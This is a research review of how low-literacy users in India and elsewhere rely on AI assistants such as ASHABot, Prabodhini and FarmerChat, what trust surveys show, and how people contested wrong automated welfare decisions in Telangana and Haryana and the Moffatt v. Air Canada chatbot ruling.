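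Many ASHAs first tested the chatbot on questions they could already answer. When unsure, some checked its replies against a handbook or with a nurse or doctor and found them correct. Over time, they checked less. While visiting an anaemic woman, one ASHA looked up a diet for her and passed it on immediately. Her confidence had a reasonable basis, but a chatbot that does well on familiar questions may do worse on the unfamiliar ones people need it for.

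In the interviews, only one ASHA recalled the chatbot contradicting what she knew. She gave two examples, including the iron tablets, and the researchers judged the chatbot correct in both. So none of the 18 described catching a factual mistake, even though a field worker had told the ASHAs in training that the chatbot could be wrong and asked them to report inaccuracies. The pilot's error rate implies that there were some mistakes to catch.

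ASHAs responded much better when the chatbot said it didn't have an answer. One who had accidentally given infants too much iron syrup asked a more senior health officer, who reassured her. Another asked three times for a list of hospitals that offered free treatment under a government scheme, then sent her patients to the two she knew. ASHAs usually dropped questions they had asked only out of curiosity. The nurses' answers rarely came, but the chatbot's admission was still useful because ASHAs then knew to look elsewhere.

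When ASHABot could not answer a spoken question, it showed the ASHA its transcript of the question. Some ASHAs saw that it had misheard them and became more careful. One woman who normally used voice preferred to ask her nurse which vaccine to give, in case the chatbot misheard her. A transcript would not warn someone who cannot read. The chatbot also showed no transcript when it misheard a question but answered anyway. Sometimes the model detected the error. When a question about a baby's slow breathing ("saans") was transcribed as one about a slow mother-in-law ("saas"), the model mentioned a possible translation error and answered the intended question.

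The ASHAs valued the chatbot partly because their supervisors couldn't see what they asked. During one crowded session, an ASHA gave two babies each other's vaccines. ASHABot told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she decided against repeated visits to check on the children. The advice may well have been right, and without the chatbot she might have asked nobody. But if it was wrong, the visits she decided against could have revealed a problem.

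More monitoring would make such errors easier to find, but it could also stop people from asking questions. A few ASHAs suspected, correctly, that Khushi Baby was reading their messages. One avoided asking about domestic violence because she feared that the question could be traced back to her.

### Finding a welfare scheme by voice

Welfare applicants often need help with an earlier step, finding out which schemes exist. *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access* (R, Voora and colleagues, 2025) compared myScheme, a form-based government app, with Prabodhini, a voice assistant that the researchers built on GPT-4o using information from the myScheme website. The 15 participants were cleaners, guards and other low-paid workers on a university campus in South India.

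| | myScheme | Prabodhini |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who got a list of schemes | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Average time, everyone who got a list | 118 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Average time, the nine who managed with both | 118 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Would like to use this one often | 2 | 13 |
| Could use this one more confidently | 1 | 14 |
| Whether participants qualified for the schemes listed | Not measured | Not measured |

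The three participants with no formal schooling benefited most clearly. None could use myScheme, but all three got a list from Prabodhini. The myScheme form was available only in English and Hindi, while most participants spoke Telugu. It also asked whether they worked in the "organised" sector and whether they had official "below poverty line" status, which many did not know. Only two people completed it without help.

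The size of the advantage is less certain. The researchers did not tell participants which app was theirs, but those who worked on the same campus may have guessed. Five of the times for Prabodhini are between three and five seconds, barely long enough to ask a question aloud.

A more serious limitation is that timing stopped as soon as a list appeared, so a list of schemes the person could not get counted as a success. The researchers noticed that myScheme's suggestions were often irrelevant or meant for another state, but they do not report checking Prabodhini's suggestions in the same way. Only two participants went on to look at eligibility or how to apply.

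A guard told Prabodhini which village he came from and asked what schemes could help him open a stationery shop. The assistant gave him a list with the eligibility rules. He had not mentioned his income or whether he was officially classed as poor, and a scheme may depend on either. Application forms are tedious partly because they collect such details. If a voice assistant doesn't collect them, the user has to check the rules himself, and he may learn only after a trip to an office that he doesn't qualify.

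An assistant could instead ask for these details one at a time in everyday words. Participants suggested replacing "urban" and "rural" with "city" and "village". *FormBharo* (2026) describes a voice agent that fills in a form over the phone in this way. A pilot in rural Maharashtra is using it to enrol low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers in a programme of care before and after birth. Fixed rules then check the mother's answers. Such rules can reject an impossible date, but if the agent mishears the month of her pregnancy as another plausible month, only the mother can correct it. She can do that without reading if the agent repeats the month to her.

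### What farmers did with FarmerChat's advice

Research on FarmerChat covers many more people and looks at what they did after receiving an answer. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) draws on phone interviews with 450 Kenyan farmers in July and August 2025. 60 Decibels, a company that surveys users of social programmes, prepared the study for Digital Green, the app's maker, and chose the farmers at random from Digital Green's user database.

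Few respondents were low-literacy users. Just over half had been to a university or polytechnic, and 1% had no schooling. Eighty percent of respondents counted text search among the most useful features, and 19% counted voice search. 60 Decibels concludes that the app is not reaching the farmers with the lowest literacy.

The farmers who did use the app were enthusiastic. For 83% it was their first service of this kind, and 87% could not easily find a good alternative. The advice had made the latest season much better, according to 78%. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the app's effect from that of good weather, but farmers clearly valued being able to ask questions at any hour.

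The differences between women and men show why satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a service works.

| | Women (%) | Men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Found all the information easy to understand | 58 | 66 |
| Reported no problems | 93 | 88 |
| Considered the advice very trustworthy | 90 | 79 |
| Applied advice in the past 30 days | 65 | 71 |

Women understood less of the advice but trusted it more and reported fewer problems. This may be because they more often learnt about the app at in-person training sessions, some of which were for women only. Their trust may be deserved, but a manager who looked only at complaints and trust would conclude that the app served women better, and might not simplify its language, a change women requested more often than men.

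60 Decibels also tried to find out whether farmers followed the advice. Interviewers who had not seen the app's replies reminded each farmer of up to three recent questions and asked what the farmer had done as a result. Analysts then compared the farmer's account with the reply. Of the 282 accounts, 39% matched the advice completely, 41% matched partly and 20% did not match. In one mismatch, the app had recommended rearing black soldier flies and the farmer had bought pesticide.

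60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* presents this as good news, which it is if the recommendations were sound. Nobody checked whether they were, so the figures cannot distinguish overreliance from calibrated trust. A farmer who followed a harmful recommendation exactly would count as a complete match.

Digital Green could fill this gap at little cost by having agronomists grade the replies it already has and comparing the grades with the farmers' accounts. Farmers' memories are imperfect and few replies might be wrong, but this would provide evidence from real farms, which the ASHA framing experiment could not.

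### Who presses the feedback button

FarmerChat's designers expected users to help correct the app and planned to use their feedback to improve its content. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for quick ratings. Farmers could also give a star rating, report that an answer was incomplete or irrelevant, and add a comment.

Few farmers used the button in practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* (High, Singh and Nemes, 2026), a case study of the app's first year. The study draws on more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 users, along with interviews and focus groups in Kenya. It does not give a response rate, so "few" could mean one farmer in ten or one in a thousand. But Singh also led the developers' own paper, and Digital Green supplied the usage data, so the researchers had no obvious motive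 to understate how many farmers used the button.

The comments that did arrive helped Digital Green find language that was too technical and recommendations for products that farmers couldn't buy. But open-ended comments were hard to interpret, so Digital Green turned to analysing farmers' questions instead. A sudden rise in questions about a pest can show that the app needs better material on it. This method shows what farmers want to know without requiring anything extra from them, but it can miss wrong answers, because a farmer who believes one may never ask again.

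ASHABot had a similar problem. A fifth of its answers came with a poll asking whether the answer was helpful, and 95.7% of the responses were "yes". But an ASHA who doesn't know that an answer is wrong can still find it helpful.

Staff can look for errors without waiting for users to report them. O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming* reports that Digital Green manually reviews 15% of its usage logs and regularly tests the app on questions with approved answers. This is a much stronger check than the button, but the manual review would be hard to sustain as the service grows. Devex's *AI for agriculture* puts the total at over 10 million questions by 2026. Reviewing 15% of those, or 1.5 million, would take 25,000 hours at one minute each. A smaller random sample from each language would be enough to estimate error rates.

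Operators can also ask users directly. When 60 Decibels phoned 450 farmers, 47 described a problem, and eight of those 47 mentioned inaccurate information. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes further work in India and Kenya, where researchers watch farmers use FarmerChat and note where they get confused. The work is planned to run until 2027. An observer may notice a misunderstanding that the farmer wouldn't report.

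Automated calls could make such follow-up cheaper when people cannot fill in a written questionnaire. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) tested several ways of surveying people with low literacy in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. These included the usual interview with a person reading out the questions, a voice survey on a website, and three kinds of automated phone call. The simplest call read out recorded questions, the second adapted its manner to the respondent's culture and replies, and the third added more human-like signals.

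The phone versions have an advantage over the feedback button and myScheme's form because they require no reading or writing. A welfare service could use similar calls to ask whether a payment had arrived. A friendlier caller might persuade more people to answer, but might also encourage them to be polite rather than candid.

### When an intermediary catches the error

Many people hear an assistant's advice from someone else. High and colleagues found that farmers often encounter FarmerChat through an extension worker or a "lead farmer", a respected farmer who advises others and helps them interpret the answers. According to Singh and colleagues, each lead farmer in Kenya supports 15 to 30 farmers. In the 60 Decibels survey, 79% of users had shared advice in the past month, about a third of them with more than ten people.

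For *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 patient navigators in the United States, who help Spanish-speaking patients with limited English get healthcare. The navigators doubted that their clients could manage without their help. Most had seen AI tools make mistakes in their own work and feared that their clients, some of whom could not read Spanish either, could not check the output. One said that AI translation "really only work[s] for bilingual people", who can see when a word doesn't fit.

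This is a prediction, because the researchers showed the navigators illustrated scenarios and did not observe or interview patients. Navigators may also overestimate how much patients depend on them. Their accounts of their current work are firmer evidence, because they describe how a person catches a misunderstanding.

One navigator said that clients often nod at the doctor and leave without understanding. When she notices this, she reminds them of a question they had meant to ask. Parents who share a bed with their baby may tell the doctor they use a crib because they know that is the expected answer. She then asks what families who share a bed should keep in mind, so the doctor can give safer advice. She can help because she knows the family and feels free to interrupt. Interpreters at her clinic must translate word for word, even when they notice a misunderstanding. A relative who only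 reads a chatbot's reply aloud provides no more of a check than these interpreters do.

No published study appears to measure how often relatives or service-centre operators in India catch an assistant's mistakes. R and colleagues mention that people pay cyber cafés to fill in forms for services that are nominally free, so paid help is common enough to matter. A helper's usefulness probably depends on the information he can consult. In the constructed case, a service-centre operator could open the farmer's payment record and see that his identity check has lapsed. A grandson who asks the same chatbot the same question would probably get the same wrong answer, although he might notice if it had misheard his grandfather. An operator who charges per visit also has little reason to discourage an unnecessary application.

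ASHAs can check ASHABot's answers against their training, and they can also make good advice more persuasive. Two women in one village were afraid that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile. Their ASHA asked ASHABot and showed them its answer, which was that irregular periods were a temporary side effect. Both came for the injection the next morning. She would presumably have been just as persuasive with a wrong answer. Another time, she played a reply aloud to 16 or 17 other ASHAs, each of whom could repeat it in her own area.

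When an ASHA (a community health worker in India) consults an assistant on behalf of many families, one wrong answer can reach all of them. Suppose the assistant answers a question wrongly 15% of the time. If 100 families each ask it separately and its errors are independent, about 15 will get a wrong answer, and they may discover the mistake by comparing answers with neighbours. If one ASHA asks once for all 100 families and passes on the answer, the average number misinformed is still 15, but there is an 85% chance that every family hears the right answer and a 15% chance that every family hears the wrong one. If the answer is wrong, checking with neighbours will seem to confirm it, because they were told the same thing.

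If the ASHA rejects about two in five wrong answers, as ASHAs did on clear questions in the framing experiment, the average falls from 15 families to about nine. An operator that finds the error later can also send the correction through the ASHA, calling her instead of 100 families, provided it kept a record of who asked and she remembers whom she told.

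## Surveys: stated trust and checking

Surveys reach more people than field studies, but they record what people say about AI, not what they do with its answers. In an influential study of trust in AI in India, *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459. Of the survey respondents, 79.2% accepted decisions made by AI. The study came out months before ChatGPT, so its figures are dated, but its account of why people accept AI is still useful. Kapania and colleagues use the term "AI authority" for people letting AI influence what they do without adequate evidence of what it can do.

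They describe four attitudes that leave users vulnerable: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. The farmer in the constructed case, who is wrongly told that payments are late across his district, could show any of them. If he had faith in the chatbot, he would not look for a mistake. If he forgave it, he would keep relying on it even after learning that the reply was wrong. If he blamed himself, he would decide that he had asked the question badly. If he was grateful, he might not complain about a free service that had spared him a trip to an office.

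Users who blame themselves for an error may not report it, even when they notice it at once. Suppose 100 callers get a useless reply and all notice, but 70 think they spoke unclearly and only 30 blame the service. If one in ten of those 30 complains, the operator receives three reports instead of the ten it would receive if all 100 blamed the service. Speech recognisers make more mistakes with dialects, so dialect speakers have more reason to complain, but they may also be more likely to blame their own speech. An operator could have the assistant say "I may have misheard you" instead of "Please speak clearly", though nobody appears to have tested whether this leads to more reports.

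CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* found in interviews with chatbot users that inaccurate or outdated answers had not put them off using chatbots again. Those who checked answers did not agree on the best way to do it.

### Newer figures from India

Ipsos (2026) reports in the India edition of its AI monitor, published in July, that 63% of respondents fully trust AI to deliver without needing to verify the output. It presents this figure under the heading "Trust, but Verify" and concludes that people still use their own judgement to check results, although the figure suggests that most respondents see no need to.

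All 1,000 respondents took part online and belonged to the top class of India's consumer classification, which ranks households by the chief earner's schooling and the durable goods the household owns. Such a household could include someone who cannot read, but that person could hardly have completed an online interview without help.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the subject, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. In India, 76% were willing to trust AI, compared with 46% across all countries, according to Open Magazine's *In AI India Trusts*. The researchers count anyone who is at least "somewhat willing" as trusting, so the 76% includes people with reservations. Open Magazine also reports that 54% of the Indian respondents had experienced or seen harm from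 AI, while 86% had experienced or seen benefits. Many of them must therefore have trusted AI despite knowing about the harm. They may have forgiven it, or reasonably judged that AI does more good than harm.

Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* reports that 64% of about 1,500 people surveyed in India's big cities trusted AI translation, compared with 38% in Singapore and 27% in Australia. The same trust would be riskier for a farmer who speaks only Bhojpuri and could not spot a mistranslation.

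### Who says they check

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) examines how much extra work people do to make AI usable. Its survey of 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, asked about problems with AI and whether they checked AI answers against another source. Overall, 84.6% said they did, most often with Google.

The analysis covers the 385 people who had reported at least one of four kinds of problem. Of those who complained of unreliable or unsupported answers, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of the rest. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037 after correction for testing four kinds of problem).

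People may start checking after getting bad answers, but they also find bad answers by checking, and a single survey cannot show which came first. The most common complaint in this group was that AI did not give its sources or explain its reasoning, which someone who already checks answers would notice. A person who cannot check answers may find few errors, report no problem with reliability and appear satisfied.

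The survey found no clear link between checking answers and connection or device trouble, which it measured by complaints of weak signal and slow loading. Of the people with such trouble, 80.7% checked answers, compared with 87.2% of the others. Oyemike and colleagues describe this difference in their results as small and not significant (p = 0.331), but in their discussion they state that these users "verify less, not more" and that poor infrastructure prevents some people from checking.

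The explanation is plausible, since checking online also needs a connection, but the survey does not establish it. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from 14 percentage points less checking among people with connection trouble to one point more. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. Everyone in the analysis had some kind of problem, so people without connection trouble were probably more likely to have complained about unreliable answers, and people with that complaint checked most.

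People who struggled with prompting or with being understood checked answers about as often as everyone else (83.3% against 84.6%), so these difficulties did not seem to lead them to check more. This matters for callers who rely on speech recognition, because if the recogniser gets their words wrong, the assistant may answer a different question.

### Whom online samples leave out

| | India, Ipsos monitor | India, 47-country study | Kenya and Nigeria |
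|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,000 | Just over 1,000 | 411 |
| How researchers found them | Online, top consumer class only | Online research panel | Adverts on X and Facebook, university and professional networks |
| University or other tertiary education | Not given | 87% | 85% |
| Main figure | 63% fully trust AI without verifying | 76% willing to trust AI | 84.6% check answers |
| Could people who cannot read take part? | Only with help | Only with help | Only with help |

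People who cannot read could have taken part in the interviews by Kapania and colleagues, but they could not have answered a written questionnaire unless somebody read it to them. The 79.2% figure also combines all respondents, so it doesn't show how people with little schooling answered.

The 47-country study offered its questionnaire in each country's main language or languages, so vernacular-language users who can read had a better chance of being included. In Kenya and Nigeria the questionnaire was in English or French. Someone who reads only Swahili or Hausa could not have completed it alone, although the survey was partly about how badly AI handles local languages.

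The Indian sample in the 47-country study matched the population on age, sex and region, but not on schooling. Only 1% of respondents, or about ten people, had lower secondary education or less, whereas a random sample of 1,000 Indians would include roughly 190 who do not count as literate. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that online samples in emerging economies are better educated, richer, younger and more urban than the population. They found that differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education. This makes the comparison between countries more credible, but the adjustment cannot show what people who never took part think.

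The missing group is large enough to change the national figure. Even if 76% of all literate Indians were willing to trust AI, the figure for all Indians could be anywhere from 62% to 81%, depending on the views of those who are not literate.

### Why stated trust and reliance differ

A country's trust score is a poor guide to whether its people check AI's answers. Nigeria's average in the 47-country study was 5.3 out of 7, the highest of any country and just above India's 5.2. Yet most of the Nigerians and Kenyans in the smaller survey said they check what AI tells them. The samples differ, but the results are compatible, since someone can think well of AI in general and still look up a medicine dose.

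Some users also follow a chatbot's advice despite distrusting it. A survey would record a farmer as sceptical if he said he distrusted the chatbot, even if he followed its advice because the agriculture office was too far away.

Overreliance also depends on whether people can check answers. Suppose two people each believe 80% of the wrong answers they hear. One can read, checks half of those she believes against a reliable website, and catches the error each time, so she acts on 40% of the wrong answers. The other cannot read and gets only one in ten checked by a neighbour who knows the rules, so he acts on 72%, nearly twice her rate, even though they trust the assistant equally.

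People may exaggerate how much they check because careful behaviour sounds good, as Oyemike and colleagues accept. Their survey also classed respondents as checkers if they named any outside source, however rarely they used it. The median respondent used one kind of source, and the survey did not test whether using it exposed any errors.

Survey results can also depend on how researchers count answers. Gillespie and colleagues report that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. This includes 24% who said they did so "rarely"; the other 42% did so at least sometimes.

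Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching what people do. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* showed participants chatbot answers with no, one or five citations, some of them random, and treated checking the citations as a sign of distrust. This measure would be misleading for people who cannot read a citation, because they would leave it unopened whether or not they trusted the answer. Researchers studying low-literacy users would have to offer a check those users could carry out, such as a free call to an adviser.

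### Are low-literacy users unusually trusting?

None of these surveys shows that low-literacy users trust AI more than other people do. In the 47-country study, people with a university education trusted AI more than people without one, and high earners were about twice as likely to trust it as low earners. The high Indian figures come from the country's best-educated people, so a lack of schooling cannot explain them.

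Educated people also admit to careless use. Employees with training in AI were more likely than others to say they regularly scrutinised its output (53% against 40%), but they were also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). The difference in careless or inappropriate use remained after the researchers controlled for how often people used AI. The experiment in which wrong AI labels misled tutors also suggests that educated people can rely on AI too readily.

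Respondents with less education and income trusted AI less, but they also used it less, so their lower trust may reflect unfamiliarity. The surveys therefore do not establish that people who cannot read are safely sceptical. Such people might trust a voice that speaks their language and answers questions about their own crops more than they trust the word "AI" in a questionnaire. The FarmerChat interviews give some reason for concern, because women found the advice harder to understand than men did but trusted it more. Most of those women could read, however, so this is not evidence about literacy.

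Employees who reported more trust in AI also reported less critical engagement, even after the researchers controlled for several other factors. Those who reported more knowledge of AI and more confidence in using it reported more critical engagement. These associations between self-reports do not show that lowering trust would make anyone check more. For low-literacy users, the better-supported concern is that they have fewer ways to check an answer. Teaching them to be suspicious without giving them a way to check could lead them to reject good advice along with bad.

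### Separating literacy from other explanations

A comparison of affluent Indians with Australians cannot isolate the effect of literacy on trust, because the two groups differ in culture, experience of AI and access to alternative services, all of which could affect trust. Nicole Gillespie, who led the 47-country study, suggested in Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* that people in emerging economies trust AI more because it offers them greater relative benefits. Her explanation is at least as consistent with a lack of alternatives as with a cultural respect for machines.

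Novelty may also contribute. In 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 out of 7 by the end of 2024. In India, it fell from 5.4 to 5.2. The researchers think experience of AI's mistakes may have made people more realistic. But they surveyed different people each time, so they cannot show that individuals became more cautious with experience.

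A better study would compare neighbours who speak the same dialect and have similar incomes but differ in whether they can read. Researchers would measure literacy with a short reading test instead of asking about schooling. Each person would then hear the same recorded answers, some of them wrong, and say which ones to follow. The researchers could vary one condition at a time.

| Possible explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
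|---|---|---|
| Having no text to reread or show to others | Readers who only hear the answers, and readers who also get them in writing | Those who only hear them follow more wrong answers |
| Other effects of not learning to read, such as less knowledge of official rules | Readers and non-readers who all only hear the answers | Non-readers follow more wrong answers |
| Novelty | People with a month's practice on the assistant, and people with none | Practice reduces the share of wrong answers followed |
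| Lack of alternatives | People with a free line to a human adviser, and people without one | The line reduces the share of wrong answers followed |
| Culture | The same test in another country, with similar schooling, experience and services | The share differs between countries |

Researchers can randomly assign people to written answers, practice or the phone line, so those groups would be fairly similar in other ways. Comparing people who can and cannot read is harder because, in India, those who cannot are more often women and may also be older or poorer than their neighbours. Researchers would have to match the groups on these traits, and some differences would remain.

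The study would need only about 170 people in each group, each judging one wrong answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 45%. To calculate calibrated trust, researchers would also have to record how many correct answers people followed.

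## Case reports: contesting a wrong answer or decision

A user who discovers a mistake still has to get someone to correct it, and case reports are the best evidence of what happens when users try. They cover cases where an assistant misinformed someone, who then missed a benefit, and cases where an automated system denied the benefit itself.

In the constructed case, a chatbot wrongly reports a district-wide delay to the farmer, whose identity check has in fact lapsed. No official has decided anything against him, so he has no order to appeal. If he asked by phone, he has no copy of the answer. The payment record will show only that he did not complete the check, which is true, so the loss will look like his own fault.

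When the state cancels a family's ration card, the family at least knows that the food has stopped. An official can look up the reason on file, and a court can order the state to check it. The farmer's missing payment would also have alerted him to a problem if the chatbot had not explained it away.

The Indian cases below are all denials by automated systems that match government records and flag people as ineligible. None involves a loss caused by an Indian-language assistant, but the cases can't show how common such losses are, because these systems aren't chatbots and someone who waits on bad advice may never learn that it was bad. The cases do show what it takes to get an Indian welfare record corrected, even when the loss is obvious.

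### Telangana's ration cards

A ration card entitles a poor household to subsidised grain. In 2016, Telangana began requiring officials to consult a system called Samagra Vedika before deciding who should have one. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes how it works. The software combines as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident and looks for signs that a household is ineligible, such as owning a car or a shop. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software accepts approximate matches. Officials may overrule it, but they have to give reasons and evidence.

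Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, lost her card in 2016. Officials held her renewal application for four years, then rejected it because the software had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a non-profit, she traced the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials accepted that the software was wrong but then refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which was also untrue. She still had no card in January 2024.

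The state defends the system as a replacement for officials' discretion, which it says was opaque and open to corruption. It also says the software assigns a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. Even if that is right, a large share of the people it flags could be wrongly flagged. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 families own a car. If the software flags 1,900 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 98,000, it is right about roughly 98% of all families, but 1,960 of the 3,860 families it flags, more than half, don't own a car.

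Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, some of them before it introduced the software, and gave the families no notice. At the Supreme Court, the state's lawyer answered that people could apply again, according to The Siasat Daily's *Supreme Court expresses displeasure over Telangana govt’s cancelling 19 lakh ration cards*. The judges said the state should have been more cautious, The News Minute reported. In April 2022 they ordered officials to verify all the cancelled cards in the field and to deal quickly with cardholders' complaints, an order quoted in Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*.

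About 492,000 applications for verification followed. By July 2022, officials had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. Pulitzer Center concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected, but the figure could be too high or too low for the cancelled cards as a whole. Eligible families had more reason to apply, which would raise it. But about three quarters of the cancelled cards produced no application, including those of families who never heard of the order or could not manage the paperwork, so the figure could also be too low. The reporters also found that officials often sided with the software even when people had proof.

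Winning in court did not bring Maher Bee's family food at once. They applied for a ration card in 2018, and officials refused them in 2021 on the grounds that they owned a car, although her husband is paralysed in one leg and cannot drive. In November 2023, the High Court held that she would be eligible when the state next issued cards. Two months later, the state was using the same technology to issue new cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), so her next application may have had to pass through the software that caused the first refusal.

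Outsiders have had little chance to find out why such errors happen. The state refused to release the source code because the company that built the software had rights over it. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) calls the system opaque and its effects extremely challenging to investigate.

### Haryana's family database

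Haryana gives each family an identity number, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, and requires it for all welfare schemes. The programme's database draws on death registers, tax returns, property records and other sources. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports that the database wrongly listed thousands of living people as dead. Others lost benefits because it overstated their income. The state has not explained whether bad data entry or faulty inference caused the errors.

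In August 2023, the chief minister said that of 63,353 people whose old-age pensions the state had stopped because of the database, 44,050 (70%) were eligible.

An earlier answer to the state legislature, Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), covers all kinds of pension. Officials had stopped 104,655 pensions and restored 67,614 of them (65%) by 18 February 2023. Yamunanagar district accounts for half of the restored pensions, probably because officials reversed a single large mistake there. In the rest of the state, they had restored 50% of the stopped pensions.

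The district figures also give some idea of how long correction takes. Of 50,864 pensions listed for 2021–22, presumably the financial year ending in March 2022, 39% were still stopped more than ten months after that year ended. Some of these pensioners were surely ineligible, so the figure doesn't measure how long eligible ones waited.

A second Haryana Assembly answer with the same title gives a much lower count of 21,034 pensions stopped since May 2022, and the two counts are hard to reconcile. According to this answer, officials checked families' incomes using tax and payroll records, electricity consumption, and local committees of five people, including a volunteer and a student. Each committee member estimated the family's income separately, and "logic-based artificial intelligence" produced the final figure.

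In December 2022, 960,235 families lost their ration cards because of these checks. Families could contest the result through two websites, and within a few months the state had reissued 130,068 cards, or 14%. This figure counts only successful requests, so the 86% whose cards stayed cancelled would include any eligible families that couldn't use the websites or didn't know about them.

### What people had to prove

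The table shows six cases. The last comes from The Haryana Story's *Dead on paper* and the others from Pulitzer Center.

| Person | Mistake in the record | Proof offered or demanded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bismillah Bee, Telangana | Husband owned a car | Registration number and real owner of the car | Still without a card after more than seven years |
| Maher Bee, Telangana | Family owned a car | Court case | Found eligible, but only once the state issued new cards |
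| Dhuli Chand, Haryana | Dead | Five visits in person, a complaint through the chief minister's website | Pension restored after about six months |
| Ram Chander and Ompati, Haryana | Both dead | Sworn statement, appearance before a district official | Pensions restored after about six months |
| Daya Kor, Haryana | She and her nine-year-old granddaughter each earned Rs 600,000 a year | Income certificate | Pension restored, date not given |
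| Lal Chand, Haryana | Dead since 2019 | Several sworn statements, appearances in person | Family record corrected in 2022, but pension stopped again in 2024 |

Most of these people discovered the problem when their money or food stopped arriving. Bank staff told Lal Chand that he was officially dead. None of them needed to understand the software to notice that something was wrong, so the step that was hardest for the misled farmer was easy for them.

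Proving their case was much harder. Dhuli Chand, who was 102, appeared before officials in person but could not persuade them that he was alive. His family went to the district offices at least ten times. Finally, he rode through town in a mock wedding procession to meet the officials again. The procession made the news, and the state released his pension after he had met a local politician. Daya Kor's son was told to get an income certificate, but the issuing office asked for the family identity record he was trying to correct.

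Correcting one database did not always correct the others. Ram Chander's family record showed him as alive in July 2022, while another government database still listed him as dead. Lal Chand's pension began in July 2024 but soon stopped because the department that had just approved it also had a record of his death. An assistant connected to only one of these databases could have reported its contents accurately and still wrongly told either man that his records were in order.

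At least three of the six people had help: Bismillah Bee from a non-profit, Dhuli Chand from a grandson, and Daya Kor from a son. Ram Chander and Lal Chand appear to have pursued their corrections themselves. The reports contain no information on whether any of the six could read, so they cannot show how much literacy matters. Journalists and campaigners also tend to report the worst cases rather than errors that officials corrected quickly. But sworn statements, certificates and websites all require reading and writing, so a person who cannot read would probably struggle without a helper.

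The Tribune has reported similar problems beyond these six people. Bala Devi had twice submitted sworn statements that she was alive but was still without her pension when she complained at a government camp. The official in charge said that her family record had now been corrected. A man in Fatehabad whose wife had died found that the state had recorded him as dead too. An official told The Tribune (*Pension predicament*) that this happened because his Aadhaar details were out of date, which made the state's mistake sound like a gap in his paperwork. The Tribune's *Rights panel serves notices on 7 officials* reports that the state human rights commission served the notices in Panipat after someone deactivated an elderly priest's family record without telling him.

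Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) and concluded that developers give Indian users poor recourse. They interviewed experts rather than users, but the later cases support their conclusion.

The errors continue. Punjab Kesari (2026), a Hindi newspaper, reported that in June 2026 Haryana told pensioners to verify their date of birth in the family database within 30 days or lose their payments, and that in July the state relaxed the rules on proof of age. The newspaper also reported that in September an 80-year-old man in Faridabad, whose pension record gave the date of his death as 26 March 2025, was asking officials to accept that he was alive.

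A deadline like the one in June could combine the two kinds of harm. A chatbot might tell a pensioner that she has until the end of the year, but the database would stop her pension after 30 days. If she appealed, the state would reply that she had missed the deadline. Her real complaint would be about the chatbot's answer, and she would need to prove what the chatbot had told her.

### A case with a screenshot

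A Canadian case shows how someone can win such a dispute. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied six days after the death. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

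British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal then ruled against the airline in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, and that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal member called the first argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

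That second point matters for people who can't check an answer. If other courts took the same view, an operator could not escape liability by pointing to an English-language guideline that contradicts its chatbot. But Business Law Today notes that a tribunal made this ruling, not a court, and it does not bind anyone in India. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on the terms of its contract without supplying them, and its representative had admitted in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words".

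### Could a caller prove an oral answer?

Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. The table compares the evidence for each part with what the farmer might have after a phone call.

| Moffatt had to show that | Evidence in the case | What the farmer might have |
|---|---|---|
| The airline owed a duty of care | Moffatt was its customer | A free government service, which may not count |
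| The answer was wrong or misleading | The screenshot and the airline's own policy page | His memory, and a recording if the operator kept one |
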